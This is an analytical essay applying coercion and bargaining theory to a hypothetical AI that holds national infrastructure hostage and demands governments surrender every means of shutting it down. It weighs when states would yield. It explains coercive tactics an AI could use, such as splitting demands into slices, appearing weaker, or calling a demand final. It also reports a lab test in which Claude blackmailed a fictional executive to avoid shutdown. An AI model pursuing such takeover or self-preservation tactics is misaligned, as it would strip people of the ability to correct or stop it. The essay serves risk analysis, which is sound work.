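# Would states yield to an AI that demanded permanent control? Resolve, irreversible concessions and threats to infrastructure

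## What a demand for permanent control would be, and the terms needed to discuss it

Coercion is the use of threats to make someone do what they would otherwise refuse to do. Governments often coerce one another, and political scientists have spent decades studying when it succeeds. Success seems to depend largely on what the threatened party would have to give up, since states will often endure great damage before surrendering something they consider vital. Research on AI safety raises an unusual case, in which an AI system makes the threat and demands a permanent end to human control over it.

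Suppose an AI system has got into the computers that run electricity, water, payments and communications in several countries. It demands that each government give up, within 72 hours, every means of shutting the system down: the passwords and keys to the data centres where it runs, the legal power to order a shutdown, and any plan to restore either. The services will keep running only if the government agrees. To show the threat is real, the system turns off the power in one mid-sized city for an hour.

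The system could get that kind of access without breaking in. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting dangerous AI behaviour from public information, describes a scenario in which institutions give an AI agent access to an energy grid, a trading system or a military network for economic or political reasons, and the agent then exploits or mishandles it. In the paper's example, a defence ministry's logistics system begins rerouting supplies based on its own threat assessments, and by the time the ministry finds out, it depends on the system too heavily to remove it quickly. That system makes no demands, whereas the one in the hypothetical above needs something from people and has to ask for it.

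### Threats, force and promises

Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished taking a thing from making someone hand it over. Taking it directly, so that the owner's consent does not matter, is brute force. An AI system that locked the operators out of its own data centre would be using brute force. Brute force can only get what requires no cooperation from the other side. For anything else, the coercer (the party making the threat) has to influence the wishes of the target (the party that must decide whether to comply). A demand for permanent control therefore only makes sense from an AI system that is strong enough to hurt governments but too weak to disable their off switches by itself, because a system that could disable them would have little reason to make a demand.

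In a fait accompli, one side seizes something before the other can respond, and relies on the other's reluctance to fight to get it back. An AI system would be doing this if it copied itself overnight onto servers abroad and left governments to tolerate the copies or hunt them down. *When the world's at stake*, an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks, argues that most of what states do to each other in cyberspace, short of armed conflict, is better described as fait accompli than as coercion. If that is right, a system with great skill at hacking might well be more likely to present a fait accompli than an open ultimatum.

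Schelling also distinguishes two kinds of threat. Deterrence uses a threat to stop a target from doing something it has not yet done, as when a government warns that it will cut power to any data centres responsible for tampering with the grid. Compellence uses a threat to make a target change something it is doing or give up something it has, as in the 72-hour ultimatum. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, traces the distinction to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling uses the word "compellence" in his chapter *The Art of Commitment*, where he describes it as the best term he could find.

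People have already made compellent demands about AI. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, until a Friday evening to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Pentagon is demanding to use Claude AI as it pleases* (2026), the government threatened to end its contract with the company, and perhaps also either to invoke a wartime law to force compliance or to bar the government's other suppliers from dealing with it. Here a state was coercing an AI company, but an AI coercing a state would likewise make a demand, set a deadline and threaten a penalty.

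A party that deters can wait forever, and hopes to. Schelling argued that a party that compels has to set a deadline that leaves enough time to comply, because a target with too much time need not do so. (Sechser found that explicit deadlines are rare, since leaders like to keep their options open.) The compelling party also has to say how much it wants, which is harder than in deterrence, because "stop where you are" is clear but "go back" leaves open how far. The AI system's demand is especially unclear in this way, because a government's ability to shut down a machine depends on passwords, circuit breakers, court orders and, in the last resort, explosives. A government that had surrendered every password could still bomb the substation that feeds the data centre. It is hard to say what full compliance would consist of, let alone how anyone could complete it and prove it in three days.

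The same system could also make a deterrent threat. If it said "leave me running, or the lights go out", it would be asking governments to refrain from doing something. Some threats are harder to classify. Sechser recounts a dispute over American threats against China in the 1950s, which some see as deterrence because they think the threats protected Taiwan, and others see as compellence because they think the threats forced China to accept the division of its country. He classifies a threat as compellent if it aims to change the material facts and deterrent if it aims to preserve them, even if the coercer only recently seized what it is now defending. By that rule, an AI system that had already escaped human control and warned people against trying to regain it would be deterring them. Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, so the system's chances could depend on whether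 it escaped before making its threat.

Two further terms describe the target's side. Stakes are how much the disputed thing is worth to a party; a government has higher stakes in its ability to shut down a dangerous system than in a sum of money it could raise again next year. Resolve is how much a party will endure before it gives way. In the notice for a talk at UC Santa Barbara, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer contrasts France, which stayed in the First World War after nearly a third of a million of its soldiers were killed, missing or wounded at Verdun, with the United States, which halted its operations in Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu. Kertzer argues that high stakes explain only part of the difference. In his account, which NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019) summarises, resolve depends on both the situation (what a party stands to lose by fighting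 and by backing down) and the dispositions of the people deciding. Two governments could therefore answer the same ultimatum differently. Resolve also can't be observed directly, so the AI system would have to guess when each government would give way.

The last term is assurance, which is the promise, stated or implied, that a target which complies will escape the punishment and further demands. In the hypothetical, it is the promise that the water will keep running. A threat without an assurance gives the target no reason to obey, because, as Schelling put it, the point of a threat is to give somebody a choice. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that both scholars and governments have neglected assurance. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable make its promise of restraint less believable. The hour-long blackout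 would convince a government that the system can cut a city's power, but the government would then have to ask what would keep the system from doing it again after the off switch was gone. Pauly does not think that an assurance has to be perfect, since targets will gamble on a doubtful promise to escape a severe enough punishment, but a target that expects to suffer either way will not concede.

### Which concessions could be taken back

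An AI system could demand many things short of permanent control. This section distinguishes demands by whether the government could later change its mind. An irreversible concession removes the target government's ability to take it back.

| Demand | How a government could reverse it | What might get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Stop paying | The sums already paid may be unrecoverable |
| A pause in an investigation | Reopen it | Evidence may have disappeared |
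| Computing power | Reclaim the machines or switch them off | The system may have used them to copy itself or grow more capable |
| Legal immunity | Repeal the law | Repeal only helps if someone can still enforce the law against the system |
| The ability to shut the system down | Nothing within its own power | Every other reversal relied on this one |

The order in the middle of the table is debatable. A month of extra computing power might make the system much harder to dislodge, whereas a parliament can quickly repeal a statute granting immunity. If so, computing power belongs lower in the table, next to the off switch, even though lending computers sounds less serious than granting immunity. The loan would shift the balance of power between the parties and give the stronger one a motive to break the deal later, which theorists call a commitment problem. A coercer could also start higher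 in the table and work down, making each demand seem too small to risk a blackout by refusing.

The nearest published scale grades outcomes rather than demands. "Loss of control" here means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately and the consequences may be catastrophic. Definitions differ on whether control can be regained. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared them and noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report refers to the absence of any clear path to regaining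 control.

Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control, based on how severe the event is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control is possible to contain, but difficult and costly. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be, and their example is human extinction. A government's surrender of its off switch to keep the water running would not fit neatly into any of these grades, because the loss would be permanent but everyone would still be alive and have water that day. The demand is arguably dangerous because its worst harm would not be visible when the government made its decision.

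### Refusal or compliance

One expectation is that governments would refuse, because the demand would meet the resolve of a nation fighting for its existence. Schelling observed that coercion can work only when complying would hurt the target less than the coercer could. A government that gave up control permanently would lose its protection against anything the AI might do afterwards, including causing the blackout the government was trying to avoid. On this reasoning, no threat could be large enough, since yielding would remove the defence and leave the threat in place. Sechser collects other reasons to think compellence is difficult, which also suggest that governments would refuse: giving in invites further demands, it humiliates the target, and people are more reluctant to lose what they have than to forgo a gain. Leaders may also feel the pain less than the public does. Schelling's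 example is Churchill, who saw the early raids on London in 1940 as a cause of inefficiency and did not consider a few casualties a reason to change policy.

The rival view is that states would comply anyway if the AI threatened systems people need to survive. Schelling offers examples that support this view too. He wrote that a landlord who wants a tenant gone does better to turn off the water and electricity than to drag the family out, because the pressure builds slowly and never gives the tenant a clear moment to fight back. In June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy and refused to leave, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, which Schelling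 attributes to the Danes submitting to the threat of violence. A cabinet whose country faced losing its water might also submit, since deaths would begin within days, while the harm from losing control would be uncertain and further off. Ministers could tell themselves that the control might not prove permanent. The AI has also written to several governments, and it might need only one to agree.

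The examples of yielding are limited guides to the hypothetical because none of them involved an irreversible concession. The tenant who loses a flat can rent another, and the French gave up a valley they had held for a few weeks. Denmark surrendered far more, but to an army that could have taken the country by force, and it regained its independence when that army lost the war. Verdun is also a limited precedent for refusal, because the French state kept functioning behind the front, with food, coal and a working telegraph.

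Much of the disagreement depends on how bad the shutdown would be. The stakes favour refusal if a society can endure it, however miserably. But if the shutdown would destroy the society, yielding and refusing both put the nation's existence at risk, and the enormous value of human control no longer settles which one a government would choose.

There is no public record of an AI system issuing such an ultimatum to a state. The closest behaviour comes from laboratory tests, such as the one reported in NDTV's *This AI Model "Was Ready To Kill Someone"* (2026), where Claude, facing a simulated threat to its continued operation, tried to blackmail a fictional company executive over an affair. In early December 2026 the US government announced work with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure to harden their systems, but said that advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread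 threat" (quoted in The Blaze, *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems*, 2026). *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that defence doctrine covers states and human groups but not a self-directed AI, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

All the evidence on how governments would answer such a demand is therefore indirect. Some comes from bargaining theory, datasets of past threats between states, and the histories of states ordered to surrender or give up their independence. The rest comes from attacks on power grids, blackouts, ransomware, experiments on how people respond to threats and to machines, and exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis with a rogue AI.

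## What bargaining theory says about concessions that cannot be taken back

Bargaining theory treats an ultimatum as a choice between two gambles. A government that refuses risks the blackout and may still lose control of the AI system. If it complies, it loses control for certain and may suffer the blackout anyway. The better gamble depends on how likely and how bad these outcomes are. The simple algebra below separates likelihood from severity. It is an illustration, not a published result, and nobody has measured the numbers in it.

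### The target's choice as a sum

Let V be the value to the government of keeping control, and C the harm the punishment would do to it, in the same units. Let t be the probability that the government is punished if it refuses, a the probability that it is punished even if it complies, and s the probability that it loses control even if it refuses.

If the government complies, it gives up V and still faces the punishment with probability a, so its expected loss is V + aC. If it refuses, its expected loss is sV + tC. Refusing is better when the second loss is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

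(t − a)C < (1 − s)V

The left side is what the government would gain by complying, a lower chance of punishment, and the right side is what it would lose, the control it would probably have kept by refusing.

Suppose the government thinks the system would carry out its threat 80% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time even after the government complied, and would escape control 20% of the time after a refusal. Complying then reduces the expected harm from a shutdown by 0.5C but increases the expected loss from giving up control by 0.8V. The government should therefore comply only if the shutdown (C) would be more than 1.6 times as bad as losing control forever (V). This answer changes a great deal if the government has different beliefs about the same threat.

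| What the government believes | t | a | s | When it complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing usually preserves control | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | If C exceeds 1.6V |
| It will probably lose control whatever it says | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | If C exceeds 0.4V |
| Complying brings no extra safety | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Never |

V is the same in every row, so a government could value control very highly and still give it up if it thought it was going to lose control anyway.

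The middle row may be the realistic one when several governments receive the same ultimatum, and each government's resolve would then depend partly on whether it expects the others to yield. Suppose ten governments receive it, and the system needs only one to yield because it could then run from that country, where no one else could reach it. If each of the other nine independently has a 10% chance of yielding, the chance that all nine hold out is about 39%. A government that refuses also runs its own 20% risk of losing control, so its chance of keeping control would be about 31%, and its threshold would fall from 1.6V to about 0.6V.

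### Why permanence raises resolve

Some concessions weaken the side that makes them, which makes the next demand harder to refuse. Paying a ransom does not have this effect, because a government that pays is poorer but can refuse the next demand about as easily as it could have refused the first. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled concessions that do, using two states that bargain over territory that is also a source of military strength. In each round the first state proposes a new division, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. War is costly and eliminates one of the two states. Each side's odds of winning depend on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a state that accepts a loss in one round has worse odds in the next.

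Fearon compared this with an ordinary dispute, over something that has no effect on power. In the simplest version, the first state can get an extra share of c(1 − δ) by demanding it, where c is what war would cost the second state and δ, the discount factor, is how much weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. When the odds of winning a war equal a state's share of the territory, the first state can get only c(1 − δ)² in a round. The second state gives up less the more it cares about the future. If war costs as much as the whole territory is worth for one round (c = 1) and δ is 0.9, the first state gets a tenth of the territory at once in the ordinary dispute, but only a hundredth per round when territory brings power.

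So fear of what comes next does strengthen resolve. In the inequality above, it belongs in V, which has to cover everything the AI system could take from a government that could no longer stop it.

Fearon's model also has a case that looks more like the 72-hour ultimatum. He imagines two states separated by a river, where each can defend itself well while it holds its own bank but falls quickly without it. Giving up a small strip of land then suddenly raises the other side's odds of winning a war. The stronger state would like to avert war by promising not to exploit that advantage, but nobody could enforce the promise. If the other state cares enough about the future, it fights rather than concede anything. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as an example. A working off switch resembles the riverbank, because a government that has one can still correct its other mistakes.

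But permanence gives a target a stronger reason to resist only if resistance has some chance of working. In Fearon's model, when the first state is strong enough, the second prefers giving up its sovereignty to fighting a war it will almost surely lose. This result matches the middle row of the table. Fearon notes that real states in that position, such as Finland in 1939, sometimes fight anyway, perhaps to build a reputation, in the hope of outside help, or because their leaders' incentives differ from their citizens'.

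*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides want, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than a war would. They may still fight if one side is about to become much stronger, because that side cannot bind itself to honour today's division once it can demand a better one. The declining side then does better to fight while it still can. In the simplest version of the model, with patient states, war is certain if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Surrendering every means of shutting down an AI system might well shift the odds by more than that.

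Powell argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle to a deal. Two states that both want an indivisible island could draw lots for it, with the odds set to match their chances in a war, and both would expect to do better than by fighting. The obstacle is that the loser would not hand the island over. Even if control over a machine is hard to share, a government and an AI system could devise some scheme for sharing or alternating it, but the scheme would last only as long as the stronger party wanted it to.

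Better information would not necessarily help the two sides agree, either. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and stopped as it grew more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. Powell thinks this history does not fit the many models of war in which states fight because they misjudge each other and would settle if they knew the facts. A government might likewise be more willing to bargain with an AI system whose aims were unclear than with one whose aims it had come to understand.

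Powell also points out that a refusal does not end the threat. A government that said no would still have a hostile system in its power grid and would have to guard against it for years. States may choose to fight when the cost of holding off an enemy indefinitely exceeds the expected cost of getting rid of it. Powell quotes President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union forever might drive the United States to war. By this reasoning, a government might not only refuse but also try to shut the system down at once and accept the blackout, an option that the simple inequality leaves out.

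The model also treats a government as a single decision-maker. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power takes its country into a war that the country as a whole would be better off avoiding, because winning would improve the faction's chances of staying in office. Similarly, ministers would have a personal reason to resist an AI system if they expected voters to punish them for surrendering, and a personal reason to yield if the system offered to keep them in office.

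### Fear of the next demand

Fearon and Powell are concerned with concessions that change what a target can do later, but a concession may also change what others expect the target to do. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) observes that states usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, and yet the threats often fail. He argues that this is because a target that gives in acquires a reputation for giving in. In a later review essay, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser summarises the theory as saying that targets fight to deter future challenges from powerful states that cannot credibly commit to restraint. The coercer's power matters because a strong state could probably come back with further demands, while a weak one might not be able to.

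According to *Goliath's Curse*, even a target that cares about its reputation will give in if the coercer recognises the damage to that reputation and offsets it with a side payment or a smaller demand. But military strength worsens the coercer's information problems, which makes this adjustment harder. Sechser's review essay lists several simpler explanations from other scholars for the failures of strong states, including that they ask for too much. These explanations are hard to separate when the demand is for permanent control, because the demand would be enormous and the coercer would also have no reason to stop making demands.

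Reputation may matter less when an AI system demands full control than when it demands partial concessions. A government builds a reputation for toughness to use the next time somebody threatens it. Once it has surrendered control completely, the AI system no longer needs to threaten it, so a reputation would not help against that system, though the government might still care what other coercers thought. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, argues that states give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges, and finds support for this in a dataset of more than 200 threats. An AI system might exploit this by presenting its demand as the last one it would ever make, which would in a sense be true. A government can refuse a small demand almost entirely out of fear of the demands that would follow, but its reason to refuse total surrender has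 to be the value of what it would lose.

### A threat works only if compliance brings safety

In the inequality, t matters only in comparison with a. If a equals t, doubling C makes the future look worse but gives the government no reason to comply. A threat therefore needs an assurance, and *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) treats the two as equally necessary.

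The assurance dilemma that Pauly describes is especially hard for strong coercers, because *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes threats more credible and assurances less so. Suppose the AI system gets into more of a country's infrastructure, and the government raises t from 0.8 to 0.95 but also raises a from 0.3 to 0.7. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, and the threshold for complying doubles from 1.6V to 3.2V. The government is now harder to coerce even though it finds the threat more credible, so the system would have done better to stay weaker, or at least to appear weaker.

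Cebul and colleagues conclude that a powerful state has to cultivate a reputation for restraint, and their survey experiment with American respondents supports the theory. Such a reputation takes time to earn. An AI system issuing its first ultimatum would have no record of keeping promises to governments it had beaten, and its past behaviour as an obedient assistant would be poor evidence because it would have just stopped obeying.

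The permanence of the concession makes the AI's promise not to harm a state that complies even weaker. In ordinary coercion, a target that complies and is harmed anyway can often withdraw its cooperation, which gives the coercer some reason to keep its promise. A state that had ceded permanent control would have given up its means of retaliating.

The coercer could try to solve this by weakening itself as part of the deal. The AI system might give up its access to the water supply as the government gave up its passwords, so that neither became helpless first. But the system's threat depends on that access, and to meet its demand, the exchange would have to end with the system beyond human control. The government would then be relying on the system's promise again.

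The value of a need not be close to one, because cutting off a country's water takes effort and may destroy things the coercer wants. In Powell's models, even a dominant side prefers a settlement to a fight that would damage the prize, which can leave the weaker side with something. An AI system whose data centres still ran on the public grid would have a selfish reason to keep the grid working. A government might reasonably find that reason more convincing than any promise, though it would want to know how long the AI would depend on the grid.

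### Cutting the demand into pieces

An AI system that expected governments to resist losing everything could split its demand into ten equal parts and threaten the same blackout for each, an approach theorists often call salami tactics. A government that weighs only the current part has 0.1V at stake, so the first threshold in the table falls from 1.6V to 0.16V. It might delay an inspection, then give up the remote shutdown codes for one data centre, then for another. After ten such decisions, the government would have surrendered all of V under a threat a tenth as severe as the one needed to get everything at once.

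One reply is that a sensible government would foresee the later demands and count all the losses at the first step. If the first concession makes the other nine inevitable, all of V is at stake from the start and the threshold returns to 1.6V. If the government thinks there is an even chance that the rest will follow, the stake is 0.1V plus half of 0.9V, and the threshold is 0.88V. The government therefore has to judge whether it faces a series of demands or a single small one, and the AI system has every reason to encourage it to believe there is only one.

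Fearon's model has a more troubling result, because the second state gives in even though it knows exactly which demands will follow. Accepting a small loss postpones the cost of a war and still lets it fight in the next round, at slightly worse odds. With a war cost of c = 1 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, postponing the war by one round is worth 0.1 to the state, the same as keeping a hundredth of the territory forever. It is therefore just willing to give up that hundredth, and it faces the same choice in the next round. Starting from an equal division, it disappears after fifty rounds without a war. Fearon's explanation is that nobody would believe a threat to fight over a small enough slice.

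The coercer can take more at each step if war would be more damaging or the target is less patient. A threat to water and power would therefore allow bigger steps than a threat to something a country could do without. If the discount factor δ is 0.7 rather than 0.9, perhaps because ministers expect to leave office soon, the coercer can take nine times as much in each round.

How far the process goes depends on how much a little extra territory changes the odds of winning when the two sides are about equal. If it changes them a lot, which Fearon calls offence dominance, the side that starts out weaker loses nearly everything. If it changes them only a little, which he calls defence dominance, the side giving ground becomes more resolved as it loses more, and the two settle at a rough balance. Either case could apply to an AI system. Extra computing power might make the AI more capable, so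 each concession would make the next easier to extract. But a government that still had soldiers, circuit breakers and control of the fuel supply might be able to give up a lot of software without losing much of its ability to stop the AI.

Fearon's result also requires that the coercer can make each demand as small as it likes. If there is a smallest possible concession, a target that cares enough about the future will fight rather than make it. Some concessions, such as surrendering a password, cannot be divided. A government with a few large safeguards might therefore hold out better than one with hundreds of minor ones that officials could trade away individually.

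The ten parts would also differ in value. If a government has ten independent ways to shut the system down and any one is enough, it loses little by giving up the first nine, and almost all of V lies in the tenth. It might plan to yield at first and refuse at the end. But the earlier concessions could have helped the system copy itself or recruit allies, making a final refusal much less likely to preserve control. If s had risen from 0.2 to 0.8 along the way, the government's threshold at the last safeguard would be 0.4V instead of 1.6V, so its resolve could be weakest when it had planned to be firm.

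Under Sechser's theory, targets could resist earlier. A state might refuse a small demand to protect its reputation and prevent later demands, even though conceding that one demand would do less harm than a blackout. Refusing could deter a coercer that was still deciding how much to demand. It would work less well if many officials faced the demands, since none of them would suffer all the consequences of appearing weak.

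The coercer also has to decide how much to demand. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser adapts the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. In his version, the target already owns the disputed thing, and refusal leads to a war that harms both sides. A coercer that knows its target is resolved asks for less, so the model predicts, contrary to the usual view, that threats succeed more often against resolved targets. It also predicts that threats from more powerful coercers succeed less often, because they make larger and riskier demands. A well-informed AI system might therefore never issue the open ultimatum, while one that overrated its strength might issue it and be refused. Sechser acknowledges that his model doesn't allow counteroffers, which real governments would certainly make, at least to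 use up some of the 72 hours.

### When the punishment destroys what control was worth

Adding C and V in the inequality is reasonable only if a country could suffer the punishment and still enjoy the full value of whatever control it kept. That may hold for a week without electricity, but not for a collapse that kills most of the population, because control over AI is valuable largely because it protects people. A government that could still switch off the AI but had few surviving citizens would have preserved little of that value.

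We can repair the sum by letting d be the fraction of control's value that the punishment would destroy. A government that refuses then keeps control with probability 1 − s, but with probability t the punishment reduces the value of that control to (1 − d)V. If the two chances are independent, the right side of the inequality becomes (1 − s)(1 − td)V. With the first set of numbers, the threshold falls from 1.6V to 0.96V when d is a half, to about 0.45V when d is nine tenths, and to 0.32V when d is 1, meaning the punishment would destroy all of control's value. The deaths also make C very large. A government with the beliefs in the first row of the table, which looked likely to refuse, would therefore comply if it took the threat of collapse seriously.

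Powell's work suggests that this kind of correction matters. In Fearon's model, war causes a fixed, one-off loss, which becomes negligible next to an endless future if a state is patient enough. Powell instead lets war destroy a fraction of everything there is to divide, now and later, so patience no longer makes the loss negligible. Under his rule, a country that would lose a fifth of the prize in a war is certain to fight if it faces a shift in the odds of more than 25 percentage points. If it would lose a third, the threshold is 50 points. If it would lose half or more, no shift can make fighting certain.

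That rule assumes that the declining state makes the offers, which lets it keep whatever the stronger side saves by not fighting. In an ultimatum, the AI system makes the offers. Powell shows that when the side demanding concessions also has all the bargaining power, any sudden increase in its strength, however small, can lead a patient target to fight, even though war permanently destroys part of the prize. If the target yielded, it would get nothing better than a chance to fight later at worse odds. Heavy destruction therefore weakens the case for refusing, but how much depends on whether the target could expect to keep anything after giving in.

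The correction so far assumes that only a refusal can end in mass death. Yet an AI system that no one could shut down might also cut off the water, or do something worse, ten years later. If both answers could lead to the same catastrophe, its size no longer helps the government choose between them. As C grows very large compared with V, the inequality reduces to whether t is greater than a. The government would then be asking which answer was less likely to end in mass death, and the assurance would matter more than the value of control.

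For that comparison, a has to include the risk in all the years after the surrender as well as the first 72 hours. If the system had a 2% chance each year of turning on the people it ruled, the chance of this happening within fifty years would be about 64%. That is below the 80% chance of punishment for refusing, so a government that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would comply. At 4% a year, the chance would be about 87%, and the same government would refuse however terrible the threat was. Ministers with three days to decide would have no good way to tell 2% from 4%, and many would probably give far more weight to deaths expected this week than to deaths expected decades later.

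## What datasets of threats between states show

Bargaining theory explains which beliefs would lead a government to yield, but finding out how often governments have yielded requires historical data. Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset lists 210 episodes between the end of the First World War and 2001. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%.

The list includes an episode if one state explicitly demands that another change something material and threatens military force if it refuses. Sechser includes threats that now look like bluffs, because the target may not have known they were bluffs. He records whether the target complied fully, partially or not at all, and notes separately whether the coercer then took what it wanted by force. The 1990 American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait therefore counts as a failed threat, even though Iraq lost the war that followed.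 Each threatened state counts as a separate episode, so an ultimatum to ten governments would count as ten.

Sechser's dataset includes only threats by one state against another, so it would exclude an AI system's ultimatum. Every state that made a threat had territory and a population that others could threaten in return. Most also wanted much less than permanent control. Their demands concerned territory in 123 episodes, policy in 99, replacing a government's leaders in 23 and reparations in 15 (some episodes involved more than one issue).

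In Sechser's data, threats succeeded half the time when the coercer also mobilised troops or made some other show of force, and only 12.5% of the time when it did not. This comparison is relevant to the hypothetical because the hour-long blackout is also a show of force. But the show of force may not have caused all of the difference, since coercers that go to the trouble of mobilising probably care more about the outcome.

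### Weaker coercers succeeded more often

One might expect stronger states to get their way more often. Sechser found the opposite.

| Coercer's position | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less on its military than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

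One of Sechser's explanations in the previous section was that strong coercers make larger demands. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book on nuclear coercion, Kyle Beardsley points out that larger demands should also change what counts as success. If a strong state demands a province and a weak one only a village, targets might refuse both equally often. The stronger state's power would then show up in how much it gained when it succeeded, not in its success rate.

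Weak states may also choose their threats more carefully. When Turkey threatened Britain, France and Italy in 1922 and 1923, it wanted their troops out of territory that probably mattered much more to Turkey than to them. A weak state with no such advantage would usually not make a threat.

These simple comparisons do not control for other differences between the cases, as Sechser acknowledges. But they suggest that an AI system could not count on success just because it could do great damage, particularly if it used that ability to justify an enormous demand.

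### Demands that threatened a state's survival

In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun examined 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1950 to 2011. The United States chose coercion in 23 of them, and the target resisted in about half of those. Haun attributes this resistance to the fact that some demands put the survival of the state or its regime at risk. He argues that no threat is likely to persuade a state to agree to its own demise while it can still resist. The Bosnian Serbs, whom he treats as a state, rejected every peace deal that required them to give up territory until they had lost that territory in battle.

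Haun (2010), in *On Death Ground*, had earlier tested this argument on 77 cases in which great powers made compellent demands of weaker states between 1918 and 2003. He considered the survival of the state, the regime and the leader separately. He coded a demand as threatening the state if conceding would endanger its control of its population, its homeland territory, its regime or the viability of its economy. An AI system's demand for permanent control would surely meet that test. For the regime, he asked whether domestic opponents were strong enough to revolt, since they might take a concession as a sign of weakness. For the leader, he used the type of government (military, single-party or personal rule) as a rough guide to how easily others could punish the leader for backing down.

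In Haun's statistical models, only the threat to the state consistently predicted outcomes. The models may have missed the effect of leaders' concern for their own survival, because his measures for regimes and leaders describe the target's politics in general rather than whether a particular concession would have toppled the regime or leader. Information about domestic opposition was also incomplete.

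The models are also limited for this question because they predict whether the great power got its way by any means, including invasion. A tally of 75 of the cases, using Haun's own codings, comes closer to showing when targets yielded.

| Demand and target | Cases | Coercion succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| State's survival not threatened | 47 | 28 (60%) |
| Survival threatened, target able to resist | 19 | 6 (32%) |
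| Survival threatened, target unable to resist | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Among states that could resist, demands that threatened their survival were about half as likely to succeed as lesser demands. Across all states, including those that could not resist, the gap was much smaller: they yielded to survival-threatening demands in 15 of 28 cases (54%), compared with 60% for lesser demands. High stakes seem to have made a large difference only when the target had some means of resisting.

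This result relies heavily on Haun's judgement of which states could resist. He considered nine unable to, including Austria in 1938 and the three Baltic states that the Soviet Union threatened in 1939, and all nine gave in. It is easy to describe a state as helpless once it has surrendered without a fight. Haun reports that his survival hypothesis correctly predicts 66% of the 77 outcomes, but that counting those nine cases against it would lower this to 55%, which he describes as only slightly better than a coin toss.

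Ten of the cases give more reason to doubt that governments would refuse an AI system's demand. Haun says that conceding in these cases would have led to the target's demise, yet he codes coercion as successful in eight of them. Five of the ten targets had no means to resist. "Demise" also covers the fall of a government, not only the end of a state. Haiti's military rulers gave up power under American threat in 1994, but Haiti survived and could choose other rulers.

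Demands that leaders step down are the closest match in Sechser's dataset to a demand for control over a country. He gives no separate success rate for the 23 episodes that involve changes of leadership. *Coercion* (Greenhill and Krause 2018) includes a chapter by Alexander Downes on why threats to remove foreign leaders succeed or fail. Sechser counts the American threat that removed the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961 as a success. A similar threat failed in March 2003, when Saddam Hussein refused to leave Iraq days before the United States invaded.

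The comparison is imperfect because a leader who steps down bears much of the loss personally, while the country may recover its independence under someone else. If an AI system offered to keep ministers in office, they would avoid that personal loss, but the country's loss would be permanent.

Haun also tested whether targets refuse because they fear further demands, the commitment problem discussed in the previous section. He assumed that this fear would be greatest when the great power had deployed more forces than its current demand required. His predictions on that basis were correct in only 43% of the cases they covered, and great powers with extra forces were more successful. The test is weak because extra forces also make a threat more frightening.

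Haun thinks great powers have mostly overcome the problem by acting in coalitions, bringing other great powers into the negotiations, or exchanging concessions a step at a time. An AI system would find it hard to use the first two methods, because there might be no outside power that could make it keep its promises.

### Nuclear threats

A nuclear threat resembles a threat to infrastructure in that the coercer can do terrible harm but cannot use the weapon to take what it wants. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) used the dataset of 210 threats to test whether nuclear weapons help states compel others. They found that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states, even after they tried to account for selection effects. According to Nina Tannenwald in Trager and colleagues, Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book gives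 a success rate of 20% for nuclear states and 32% for other states.

*Standoffs*, a chapter of that book, gives three reasons. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory or rescuing hostages, and may destroy the thing in dispute. Using them would also provoke a severe international backlash. And a coercer is seldom fighting for its survival, so what it hopes to gain is rarely worth that backlash.

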